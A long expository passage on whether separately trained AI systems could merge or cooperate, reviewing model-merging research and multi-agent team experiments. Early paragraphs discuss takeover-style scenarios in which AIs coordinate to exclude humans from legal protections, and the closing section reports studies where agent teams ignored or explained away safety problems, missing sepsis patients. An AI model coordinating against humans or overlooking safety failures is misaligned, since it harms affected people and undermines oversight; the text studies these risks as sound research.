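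Owners could also want a shared system. Critch and Russell wrote about people, companies and countries building an AI together, and hoped that better ways of sharing one would help prevent an arms race. Two governments that can't agree on a joint system's policy may each prefer to build their own. Critch and Russell's theorem makes agreement more attractive, because each government can expect events to prove its own beliefs right, and the system would then favour that government.

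### Cooperation without a merger

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how AIs would use their ability to cooperate. Hanson argued that economists already understand how entirely selfish creatures cooperate. He thought such creatures might have to spend somewhat more on policing than people do, but that a global economy would survive. He also said AIs could reveal parts of their minds to show that they were honest or committed to an action. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could monitor all its investments at once and inspect the source code of its advisers. He feared that AIs would have "no trouble coordinating" to cut humans out of their legal systems, even if no single AI had got far ahead.

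Hanson expected the law to protect people. Dai quotes a passage in which Hanson compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in, where the most important thing is that the inhabitants respect your property. If the robots use the same laws to keep peace among themselves, they have a reason to uphold them. Dai answered that AIs that had merged their utility functions would need no laws to keep the peace.

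Yudkowsky's fear doesn't depend on a merger, because AIs could keep their separate goals and still agree on laws that protect only AIs. Hanson's argument works best if it is hard to take away people's rights without making AIs doubt their own, but AIs that can inspect each other's code might find this fairly easy.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on how far ordinary arrangements can go. The researchers told six language models each to maximise its own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting (letting the others down). They measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, from 0 per cent if everyone defects to 100 per cent if everyone cooperates.

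| Arrangement | How it works | Share of the gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Players choose once | 7% |
| Reputation | Partners change, but players see one another's past choices | 23–32% |
| Repetition | The same players meet again | 59% |
| Mediator | Players may let a third party choose for them | 70% |
| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on what each does | 80% |

When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models scored best, repetition, mediators and contracts each achieved at least 99 per cent of the gain. A mediator resembles a small, reversible merger, since one decision-maker acts for everyone who has delegated to it. Contracts did better than mediators without combining the decision-makers.

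However, the researchers' software made every payment and carried out every mediator's published plan. The results show the value of reliable enforcement, which two AIs in conflict may not have. Companies that use AI agents can usually rely on courts, so they have little need for the successor AI that Dai describes. The case for a merger is much stronger for AIs powerful enough to ignore any court, such as systems that run rival countries' armed forces.

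Dai later described a simpler way for one agent to take over. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, also from 2019, starts from the premise that coordination problems limit a firm's size. If all the workers were copies of an AGI that served the chief executive, they would have no conflicting interests, and that limit would largely disappear. Dai saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI shouldn't control a whole economy, and thought that some countries might nationalise their industries to bring this about. The copies would not need explicit utility functions or negotiated weights, but the AIs they displaced would get no compromise.

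## Experiments that combine separately trained models

Dai imagined very capable AIs that would build a joint successor and hand everything over to it. Human researchers already try something cruder by averaging the weights of two trained networks. For most pairs of networks, the result is useless.

Suppose networks A and B each have one input, two hidden units and one output, and both have learned to output whatever number they receive. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by one weight, applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and multiplies the result by a second weight. The output is the sum of what the two units produce. Network A computes

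x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

so its first unit deals with positive inputs and its second with negative ones. Network B does the same thing with the two units in the opposite order.

| Network | First unit (weight in, weight out) | Second unit (weight in, weight out) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| B | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average after swapping B's units | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

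The average of two perfect networks outputs 0 whatever it receives. If somebody swaps B's units first, the average is a perfect network again.

The hidden units of a network can change places, along with their weights, without affecting its behaviour. This is called permutation symmetry. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the number of equivalent orderings as (n!)ᴸ for a network with L hidden layers of n units each. A network with two hidden layers of ten units has about 13 trillion, and nothing leads two separate training runs to the same one.

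Researchers measure how badly two networks clash by their loss barrier. A network's loss, written ℒ, is a measure of its errors. If λ is the share of A in a blend of the two networks' weights, the barrier is the largest value, for any λ between 0 and 1, of

ℒ(λA + (1 − λ)B) − [λℒ(A) + (1 − λ)ℒ(B)]

The barrier is how much worse the blend gets than the two original networks as it moves from one to the other. A blend of the two small networks outputs (2λ − 1)²x. With an input of 1 and squared error as the loss, the loss is 0 at both ends and 1 halfway between them, so the barrier is 1 before the swap and 0 after it.

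### Why models with a common ancestor merge well

Developers avoid the ordering problem if they start from the same base model, because its units normally stay in the same positions during fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular use. Song and Zheng call this shared starting point the single most important condition for merging language models.

The best-known method is task arithmetic. For each fine-tuned model, the developer subtracts the base model's weights to get a "task vector", the list of changes that fine-tuning made. The developer then adds all the task vectors to the base:

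merged weights = base + α(τ₁ + τ₂ + …)

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the task vectors and α sets how strongly to apply them. Suppose three weights in the base model are 0.50, −0.20 and 0.80. Fine-tuning on mathematics changes them by 0.10, 0 and −0.05, and fine-tuning on code changes them by 0, −0.10 and 0.05. With α equal to 1, the merged weights are 0.60, −0.30 and 0.80. The first two weights keep what each model learned. On the third, the two changes cancel, and both models lose something. Later methods try to reduce this interference, for example by dropping small changes and letting the majority decide whether a weight should go up or down.

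In *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) offers an explanation of why such simple arithmetic works. If fine-tuning consisted of one update based on all the training data, the task vector would be the direction that reduces the loss on that task, multiplied by the step size. Adding two task vectors would then equal one training step on both tasks together. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so the match is only approximate, and it gets worse as the steps get larger. Task vectors also work in reverse, so subtracting the vector of a model trained on toxic text makes the base model less toxic.

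Merging takes so little computation that hobbyists can sometimes do it without a graphics processor. According to Crisostomi, about 30 per cent of the models on one popular leaderboard for open language models were made by merging. Some usefully combine different skills, such as one model's ability to write code and another's ability to use Japanese. The two original models may have been developed separately by people who had never heard of each other, but both developers must have chosen to start from the same published base model.

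Models fine-tuned from the same original can still fail to merge if their weights have moved too far apart. Song and Zheng give an upper limit on how much averaging two fine-tuned models can raise the loss, and this limit grows with the square of the distance between their weights. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one 7-billion-weight model for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. When the copies had only ordinary fine-tuning, the averaged model scored 36.9 on a set of 19 benchmarks, compared with 31.3 for the original model. When the training also included mid-training, a longer stage of learning from large collections of specialised text, the averaged model scored 6.5 and could do almost nothing.

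### Averaging networks that have no common ancestor

Networks that began from different random weights might be merged by first finding the right reordering of their units. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) reports trying this on two older image-recognition designs, VGG-16 and ResNet-20. A substantial loss barrier remained between networks of standard width, but it fell to zero when the researchers made the networks much wider by adding many more units to each layer. They could not tell whether narrow networks had no suitable reordering or whether their method had failed to find one.

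Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that sufficiently wide networks can be merged without reordering their units. Most researchers had assumed that width helped because it gave them more reorderings to choose from. The team widened three kinds of image classifier by a factor of 16 or 32, trained pairs of them separately, and averaged the weights. The merged networks lost between 0.5 and 2.7 percentage points of accuracy. Reordering the units to match similar ones increased the loss in three of the four tests, to between 4.9 and 7.0 points.

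A larger version of the small example shows how this is possible. If each network has four hidden units instead of two, and A uses only the first pair while B uses only the second, averaging them halves every weight in use. Each pair then contributes a quarter of x, so the merged network outputs half of x, and doubling that output gives exactly x. The merged network still contains both originals, which don't interfere with each other because they use different hidden units.

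Wide networks come close to this arrangement. Ito and colleagues showed that a merged network behaves like an ensemble, which runs both originals and averages their answers, except that the signal shrinks at every layer. The shrinking doesn't change which answer ranks highest, but it makes the network's confidence far too low, so the researchers had to rescale its outputs to bring the loss barrier close to zero. Averaging also worked only with strong enough weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that encourages a network to leave much of its capacity unused.

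The method would take an enormous amount of computing power for a language model. Most weights connect one layer to the next, so making every layer 16 times wider multiplies the number of weights by about 256. A model with 7 billion weights would grow to around 1.8 trillion.

A follow-up method needs much less width. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, reorder the units for the opposite purpose from earlier methods. They don't try to place similar units together. They look for an ordering in which each network's weights ignore the other's signals, as A and B did with four units. The condition they call reciprocal orthogonality is

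W_A h_B = 0 and W_B h_A = 0

where h is the signal leaving a layer of one network and W is the set of weights in the next layer of the other. No reordering may satisfy this exactly, so the method searches for one that comes close. It can do so from the weights alone or with the help of unlabelled images. The table gives test accuracy for the second version.

| Classifier and images | Originals | Plain average | Similar units matched | Interference reduced |
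|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, 512 units per layer, handwritten digits | 97.6% | 93.4% | 97.6% | 97.1% |
| Same network, pictures of clothing | 87.9% | 72.5% | 82.9% | 85.1% |
| VGG-11, standard width, 10 classes of photograph | 86.7% | 60.9% | 80.4% | 87.0% |
| ResNet-20, 16 times wider, 10 classes | 91.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 92.0% |
| VGG-11, twice as wide, 100 classes | 65.6% | 37.9% | 54.2% | 64.6% |
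| ResNet-20, 32 times wider, 100 classes | 74.5% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 73.2% |

Merging added little in these tests because both networks had learned the same task from the same images. The more informative experiments merged networks that had learned different things. The researchers split the ten classes of photograph into two sets of five and trained a ResNet-20, 16 times wider than standard, on each set. They then reordered one network and added the weights instead of averaging them, which avoids the shrinking signal. The merged network correctly classified 83.3 per cent of images from both sets, compared with 79.5 per cent for an ensemble of the two original networks and 65.3 per cent for another merging method. Simple networks trained on digits and clothing also merged well, though the merged network was slightly less accurate than the ensemble.

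This test was easier than it sounds because the merged network kept only five outputs, each covering one class from each set. The first output meant "aeroplane" or "dog", so the network never had to tell the two apart. All the experiments used small pictures, and the two original networks always had the same architecture. Ito and colleagues leave language to future work.

The closest models to language models that researchers have merged in this way are two audio models, HuBERT, which learned from speech, and MERT, which learned from music. They had different random starting weights, data and training goals. Both combine an image-style network with a transformer, the design behind most language models. In *A correlation-permutation approach for speech-music encoders model merging*, Ritter-Gutierrez, Lee and colleagues (2025) played 10,000 clips to both models and reordered MERT's units so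 that those responding to the same sounds lined up. Inside the transformer, they first matched attention heads, which are groups of units that each detect a particular kind of relation, and then matched the units within each head. The merged model scored 14.83 points more on average than a blend without reordering, and it kept most of HuBERT's ability with speech. However, it was nine-tenths HuBERT and one-tenth MERT, so it is more like a speech model with some musical knowledge than an equal union of the two.

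### Moving skills between model families

Reordering can't help when two models have different numbers of layers or units, because a weight in one then has no counterpart in the other. Language models from different companies normally differ in this way. In *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a method called HeteroFusion to attempt a more limited transfer between Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

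HeteroFusion moves adapters instead of whole models. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original ones alone. It changes a large weight matrix W to

W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of the size that Chen and colleagues used has about 65,000 numbers, while the matrix itself has nearly 17 million.

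The researchers trained a set of Qwen adapters, each for one task, and a Llama adapter for one of the same tasks. HeteroFusion then pairs parts of the two models that do the same job, such as the parts that direct attention. It matches layers by counting from the end because the models differ in depth. A separate network takes the Qwen adapters as input, filters out signals that appear specific to Qwen, and predicts a correction to B in the Llama adapter. Keeping A fixed limits how much the correction can disturb what Llama has already learned. The researchers trained this separate network on 300 examples from every task involved.

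They tested the result on six information extraction datasets, which require a model to find names in a text, identify how they are related or assign them to types. The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed items and false ones.

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| A separate Qwen model fine-tuned for each test | 84.4 |
| A separate Llama model fine-tuned for each test | 78.4 |
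| HeteroFusion, from Qwen to Llama | 71.4 |
| Llama trained on the same small sample, without Qwen | 67.6 |
| FuseLLM, which distils other models into Llama | 63.2 |
| UniTE, which combines the models' predictions as they run | 41.8 |

HeteroFusion beat FuseLLM by 8.2 points, but the fairest comparison is with the Llama model that learned from the same small sample. The Qwen adapters added only 3.8 points to that model's score. More than half of that gain came from one of the six tests, and on two others HeteroFusion did slightly worse than Llama without any help. Adding adapters from a third family, Mistral, didn't raise the average. On GLUE, a broader set of language tasks, HeteroFusion's lead over FuseLLM was only 1.2 points.

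So some of the Qwen specialists' advantage did transfer to Llama through the weights, which is more than Yudkowsky's 2008 argument about AIs of different designs would suggest. But Qwen's own specialists scored 84.4, and most of their advantage did not transfer. A developer with enough training data would do better to fine-tune Llama directly. The method is more useful to someone who has another developer's adapter but only a handful of the examples it was trained on.

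### Mixtures of experts from separate builders

A mixture of experts avoids most of the trouble with averaging because it keeps the networks' specialised parts separate. In a transformer, each layer has an attention part, which relates words to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word individually. Designers can keep one copy of the attention part and install several feed-forward parts as experts, with a router to choose among them. But experts trained separately may not be able to use the signals they get from the shared parts.

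In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), mainly at the non-profit research institute Ai2, solve this by agreeing on the shared parts first. Every data owner starts with the same public model of 7 billion weights, adds one new expert beside the public one, and trains only the new expert on private data. The new experts are trained separately, but each learns to work with the same unchanged public expert and so, indirectly, with the others.

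Each owner also trains a row of numbers for the router. The router compares the internal representation of each word with every row and sends the word to the experts whose rows match best. Combining the work of seven owners then mostly means stacking their rows and installing their experts. Because each private expert was trained against only the public one, the router may send it too many words once there are others, so the researchers make the router slightly less likely to choose any private expert.

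The largest test used seven collections of text, including news, computer code, academic papers and Reddit posts. The public model averaged 42.4 on 31 tasks. None of the seven specialist models did better alone, because each had lost much of its general knowledge. The combined model scored 52.4, compared with 47.6 for an earlier method that runs the separate models and averages their predictions. In a smaller test with three private collections, the combined model scored 46.7 before any final tuning of the router. When the researchers trained the specialists without the frozen model alongside them, the score fell to 38.8, barely above the public model's 36.9.

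Owners can withdraw by removing their expert, without harming the rest of the model. They don't have to show anyone their data, although the model can leak some of it. Shi and colleagues gave models the beginnings of 10,000 mathematical documents and tried to make them reproduce the rest. The model with the mathematics expert reproduced 0.7 per cent of the documents, compared with 0.1 per cent for a model that had not been trained on them. The researchers recommend extra protection during training for sensitive data. One team played all seven owners, so the experiment shows that the design works but not that seven real organisations would adopt it.

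FlexOlmo's experts learned only from raw text. Its successor, BAR, also puts them through the later stages of training that turn a language model into a useful assistant. Morrison and colleagues found that freezing the shared parts no longer worked, because an expert in using tools, for example, has to learn new symbols for calling them. That expert scored 20.3 on tool use with the shared parts frozen and 46.4 with the relevant ones free to change. BAR therefore lets the shared parts change slightly during training and averages the experts' copies at the end. The averaging does little harm because the copies are still similar.

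With experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, BAR scored 49.1. Retraining the whole model on everything scored 50.5, but that retraining has to be repeated whenever one skill needs an update. When the researchers replaced an old code expert with a better one, the code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9 and the other scores hardly changed. BAR's score for ordinary chat fell from 48.9 to 38.7, though retraining lowered it too. BAR also performed poorly unless at least four of its five experts were active, so it saved little of the computing power that mixtures of experts normally save. If somebody improves the base model, every expert has to be trained again.

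Both designs require builders to agree on a base model before they start. In *Symphony-MoE*, Wang, Peng and Yu (2025) tried to assemble a mixture from models that already existed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5, its programming version and the older Qwen2 into four specialists in general knowledge, mathematics, code and science. They reordered the units in the specialists' feed-forward parts so that units in the same position responded similarly to the same text. They then kept these four parts as separate experts and blended the attention parts into one. Finally, they trained the combined model on 5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) so that it would learn how to use its experts.

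With experts of 1.5 billion weights each, the mixture averaged 44.1 on five benchmarks, while the best of the four specialists averaged 41.0. On medical questions, which none of them had specialised in, it scored 35.3 against 30.4. The contribution of the reordering is less clear. Wang and colleagues report that the scores fall to 33.94 and 26.92 without it, but these figures are identical to those they give for a competing method, so the comparison may not isolate that step. All the source models came from one developer and had the same architecture. Wang and colleagues name this as a limitation, and it rules out most combinations of models from rival laboratories.

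### Distillation and direct links between networks

Distillation has the fewest technical requirements. The student can have any architecture, and if it learns from the teacher's written answers, the developer needs only those answers. Some versions train the student to copy the probability that the teacher gives to each possible next token. These probabilities carry more information because they show how likely the teacher was to produce each alternative, but the developer needs access to them. They are also harder to copy when the two models have different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. If one model treats "undo" as a single token and the other splits it into "un" and "do", their probabilities apply to different pieces of text. FuseLLM therefore has to align the tokens before it can combine the probabilities from several teachers.

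FuseLLM may have done poorly in the Llama experiments more because the sample was small than because of any weakness in distillation. With enough questions and computing power, a student model can learn a great deal from a teacher model. But distillation is slow compared with copying weights. Crisostomi recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared it to a student listening to a teacher and gradually learning to reproduce what the teacher knows. Identical networks don't need distillation and can share what they learn at once.

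Distillation alone doesn't reduce the number of systems. The teacher doesn't change, and the student becomes more like it. Distillation could still lead to a merger if an owner distilled several models into one and then retired the originals. If rivals distilled from one another's models, the models would become more similar in ability but stay separate.

Linking networks directly comes closer to merging them while they run. Reordering units is a special case of the translations that Chen, Merullo and colleagues fitted between language models. For the two small networks, the matrix in their formula would swap the first unit with the second. In general, the matrix can mix many units, so it is far more flexible than reordering.

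A developer can build a reordering of units into a network's weights because ReLU treats each unit separately. In networks like A and B, the developer usually can't do the same with a general translation, because it mixes units, and mixing them before ReLU can give a different result from mixing them after. For example, if two units carry 1 and −1, applying ReLU to their sum gives 0, but applying it to each and then adding gives 1. Both networks therefore have to keep running, with the translator between them.

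Two models linked by a translator share more than agents that exchange only messages, but the developer can remove the translator and get both models back unchanged. They would merge in the strict sense if the developer kept training them together until neither could work alone. A link also requires both owners to give access to their models' internal states while the models run. Competitors have reason to refuse, because anyone who can read those states on demand can learn far more about a model than an ordinary customer can.

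### What developers would have to agree on

The methods differ most in what the builders need to have in common before anybody tries to join their systems.

| Method | What must match beforehand | What the builders must hand over | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | Base model, and so architecture and tokenizer | Weights | None |
| Reordering and averaging | Architecture | Weights, sometimes sample inputs | None |
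| HeteroFusion | Parts with similar functions, related tasks | Adapters and examples | A little |
| FlexOlmo and BAR | Base model and design of the experts | Trained experts | Little or none after joining |
| Symphony-MoE | Architecture | Weights and sample text | 5 billion tokens |
| Distillation | Nothing, if the student learns from text | Answers, or probabilities | A lot |
| Linked internal states | Enough similarity for a translator to work | Access to both models as they run | Enough to fit the translator |

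Some of these barriers would remain even if two competing laboratories exchanged the weights of their best models. The laboratories could not average the weights unless the architectures were identical. Even then, nobody has shown that reordering works for large language models, and its success with small image classifiers is weak evidence that it would. The laboratories could still distil one model into the other, or connect the two with a translator. Neither requires a scientific breakthrough, though both would take computing power and engineering.

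Other barriers exist only because developers made their choices separately. FlexOlmo avoids the problem of matching units between unrelated networks by having everyone start with the same frozen model. Companies that build on the same published weights already share a starting model, even if they never planned to combine their work. The leading closed laboratories don't share one, so they would have to give up their own base models or train new experts for a common one.

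Distillation, which trains one model on another's output, is the clearest case where the barrier is consent. Any customer can buy the text it requires, so the obstacle is mostly the seller's terms of use. A developer can therefore copy some of a competitor's ability without the competitor's agreement, but can't get its weights that way.

Developers who cooperated fully might have little reason to merge finished models, because they could pool their data and train one model from the start. In the smaller FlexOlmo test, the combined model scored 47.8 after its router had been tuned, while a mixture trained on everyone's data together scored 51.5 but used about twice the computing power. Full retraining also beat BAR, though by only 1.4 points. Joining separately trained parts is most useful to organisations that don't trust each other with all their data, such as hospitals that may not share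 patient records but could, with suitable protection, share an expert trained on them.

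## Experiments that make AI agents work as a team

Companies that can't or don't want to combine their models' weights can still let the models exchange messages. This is the loosest way to join models and the easiest to arrange, because neither company has to reveal anything about its network. Researchers usually test it by giving the same job to a team of agents and to a single agent.

### Teams and single agents on the same budget

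A team of agents may beat a single agent only because it does more work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, controlled for this by giving teams and single agents the same total reasoning budget, about 4,800 tokens per attempt. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Most teams had three working agents. In some teams, the agents worked alone and a program combined their answers at the end. In others, they debated as equals, took instructions from an orchestrator, or did both. The table gives the average share of tasks completed.

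| Tasks | One agent | Three agents and an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

Teams that debated did slightly better than a single agent at office work and web research. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent at planning, and teams whose members worked separately scored only 17 per cent. Across all six sets of tasks and all kinds of team, the average change in performance from using a team was close to zero.

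Financial analysis gained from teamwork because it splits easily into separate tasks. One agent can read the regulatory news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can work out the effect on operations, without waiting for one another. A single agent has to do these tasks one after another and tends to run out of budget before it has looked widely enough.

In Minecraft, each step changes what is available for the next. To make a wall from diorite, a type of stone, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. An orchestrated team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, and the messages between agents used up the token budget. Across all the tasks, a single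 agent averaged 7.2 turns and an orchestrated team 27.7. Each had 4,800 tokens in total, which leaves about 670 per turn for the single agent and 170 for the team. When each step depends on the one before, the team also has more handovers where something can get lost.

Larger teams make the shortage worse. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns (T) grows faster than the number of agents (n):

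T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)¹·⁷²⁴

By this formula, three agents need about 24 turns and ten need about 157. The researchers tested up to nine agents, and teams running one older Google model did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) similarly reports that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. In *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) review evidence that adding members and variety to human groups also helps up to a point and then does harm.

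Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could do about 45 per cent of the tasks. This is the most reliable statistical result in the study by Kim and colleagues, though office work is a partial exception. It suggests that better models will make teams less useful for any given kind of task, while people move on to harder tasks where teams may help again. How much a team helps also varies between developers. On web research, using a team raised GPT-5.2's score from 45 to 48 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 36 to 50, although the two models had the same score for general ability.

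In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) reached a similar conclusion about questions that require linking several facts. With equal budgets for reasoning, single agents did as well as teams or better. They explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that a summary of a document can't contain more information about the document's subject than the document itself. A single agent that makes perfect use of everything it has read is therefore at no disadvantage to a team that passes summaries around. They also predict that teams will catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long text, or when the team gets more computing power.

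Many buyers would pay for more computing power to get a better result. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) let teams of agents spend more on rebuilding 200 programs. The agents could run each original program and read its documentation, but couldn't see its code. Teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat a single Sol agent but cost three to seven times as much, and most also took longer.

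Planning was the best stage to delegate. Workers explored different parts of the original program at once, and the lead agent then wrote the code itself. Delegating only the planning did as well as delegating every stage, at half the cost. A Sol lead with cheap models as planners got 47.5 per cent of the improvement that an all-Sol team brought, for 13.9 per cent of the extra cost. When the cheap models wrote the code instead, the result was worse than with no team. This gives some support to the patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues describe, in which a good orchestrator gets a lot out of cheap agents, but here all the models came from one developer.

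### More hands or different skills

Most of these teams consist of copies of one model with different instructions, so the copy playing the lawyer knows no more law than the copy playing the accountant. The Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* calls such specialisation "often superficial" and concludes that the efficiency gains of today's AI groups often come from working in parallel rather than from specialisation. It leaves open whether this will change. Specialisation helped human groups a great deal, and the paper gives the example of Einstein, who could not have derived general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food.

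Models from different developers might bring real differences to a team. Such teams bear most directly on whether separately built systems have a reason to join, but there is much less evidence about them. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research, and only one combined models from different companies. In that team, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave instructions to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5. The team completed 17 per cent of the tasks, 20 percentage points less than the comparable team of copies. The mix of developers may not be the cause, because teams that mixed strong and weak models from the same developer usually did badly under an orchestrator too.

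Mixing models helps more when agents answer the same question separately or debate it, because different models' mistakes overlap less. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates how many independent agents a debating team is equivalent to, much as Begin and colleagues did for forecasters. It compares teams of copies of one model with teams that mix Qwen, Llama and Ministral, which come from three developers.

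| Questions | 30 agents of one kind are worth | 30 mixed agents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Hard general knowledge | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| Hard arithmetic | 1.79 | 2.25 |
| Graduate-level science | 1.15 | 1.27 |

The mixed teams were better on all three, but thirty agents that are worth 1.3 make an expensive team.

Different training may matter more than different owners. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) combined the forecasts of several models. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro improved the score by at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two, because they make much the same predictions. Adding an open OpenAI model, which the researchers had trained further, improved the score by about 2.7 points. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) found that choosing models partly by how little their errors overlap works better than choosing the best individual models.

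Medical diagnosis gives an example more favourable to mixed teams. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026) combined OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one test, Gemini scored 20.0 per cent alone and Claude 19.4, yet the mixed team beat a team of o4-mini copies, which scored 35.8. A team of Gemini copies also scored 33.9 and a team of Claude copies 32.7, so most of the improvement over a single model came from using a team, whether or not it was mixed.

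*AgentFugue* (2026) goes further by letting the agents share a memory while they search for answers. The researchers started with a Qwen model and added models from DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi one at a time. Every model did better with the others' notes, and the weaker ones improved most. A small mixed team matched the largest team of copies of one model. Some of the improvement came from the stronger models' help. The gains from mixing shrank but didn't disappear when *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) compared mixed teams with the best team of copies at the same price. On software repair, some mixtures did clearly worse.

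Agents have more trouble when they must act together. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in a survival game where some tasks require agents to act at the same moment or finish what another has started. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8 per cent of the possible reward for ordinary tasks but only 4.2 per cent for coordinated ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on coordinated tasks, earning 17.5 per cent compared with 13.8 per cent for ordinary ones. In a first trial of mixed teams, teams of different models got further with ordinary tasks than teams of copies of the same model, but coordinated less well.

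Newer models still vary a lot as teammates. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested models at their lightest reasoning settings and scored them on eight aspects of teamwork. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 76.6 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 65.5. The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all scored 100 on the easiest aspect, but none scored above 30 on another.

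### Testing whether a group acts as one

A group can score well without acting as a unit, as when three agents read three documents and never influence one another. Riedl tried to measure coordination directly with a guessing game in which ten agents had to reach a hidden total without communicating.

His approach separates two kinds of information, synergy and redundancy. Suppose two agents each hold a random secret digit. Neither digit alone gives any clue to whether the two match, but together they give the answer, which is synergy. If both agents hold the same digit and somebody wants to know what it is, the second agent adds nothing to the first, which is redundancy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) points out that neither kind predicted success by itself in Riedl's game. Groups did better when they had both, because redundancy meant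 that the agents were pursuing the same target and synergy meant that they had taken different roles in reaching it.

Copies of one model have difficulty taking different roles because they tend to respond alike to the same situation. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) had groups of nine copies choose how to use a shared resource, with eight jobs to complete. Groups of OpenAI's Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average fell to 5.12 when every prompt in a group contained the same number, and rose to 7.25 when each contained a different number. Across all groups, these two conditions had the same prompts and almost the same mix of choices, so the improvement came from agents within each group choosing differently. Gemini's groups also improved, from 5.04 to 7.25, but Anthropic's Haiku made the same choice whatever number its prompt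 contained.

Kim and colleagues tried to measure whether messages between agents tell them anything useful. They estimated the team's chance of success (p) before and after it coordinated, and calculated the information gained as

½ log₂(variance before / variance after)

where the variance is p(1 − p). If the estimated chance rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09 and the team gains 0.74 bits. In financial analysis this number was a good guide to how much the team helped, with a correlation of 0.71, but in Minecraft the correlation was only 0.18. The measure has an odd feature, which is that a fall from 50 to 10 per cent gives the same 0.74 bits. It shows that the agents became more certain, not that they were right to.

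### Why a team can be less safe than its members

A group of agents may make a choice that the same model would reject working alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the exercise, treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and any missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000, but the agents had to choose between the two goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average to at least $1,445.

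In one version, a single agent wrote the whole program. In another, a manager divided the work among eight coders, all running on the same model. The researchers repeated each version about 30 times for each of five models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's programs caught 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 points or less for two weaker models.

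Better models seemed to make more dangerous teams on this task, but a second task gave a different order. The agents had to recommend news articles that would attract many readers while keeping misinformation to 5 per cent, which was also impossible. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how safely a team will act from how its model acts alone, or from how the team did on another task.

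Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for the tendency of people in a group to leave it to somebody else to act. Each coder kept to its own part of the program. Teams tested the finished program on real data less often, so they discovered less often that it would miss patients. When an agent did discover this, it was more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent.

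The researchers tried many remedies. Group chats helped some models but weren't reliable. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap in the sepsis task, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't close it either. The most effective remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work.

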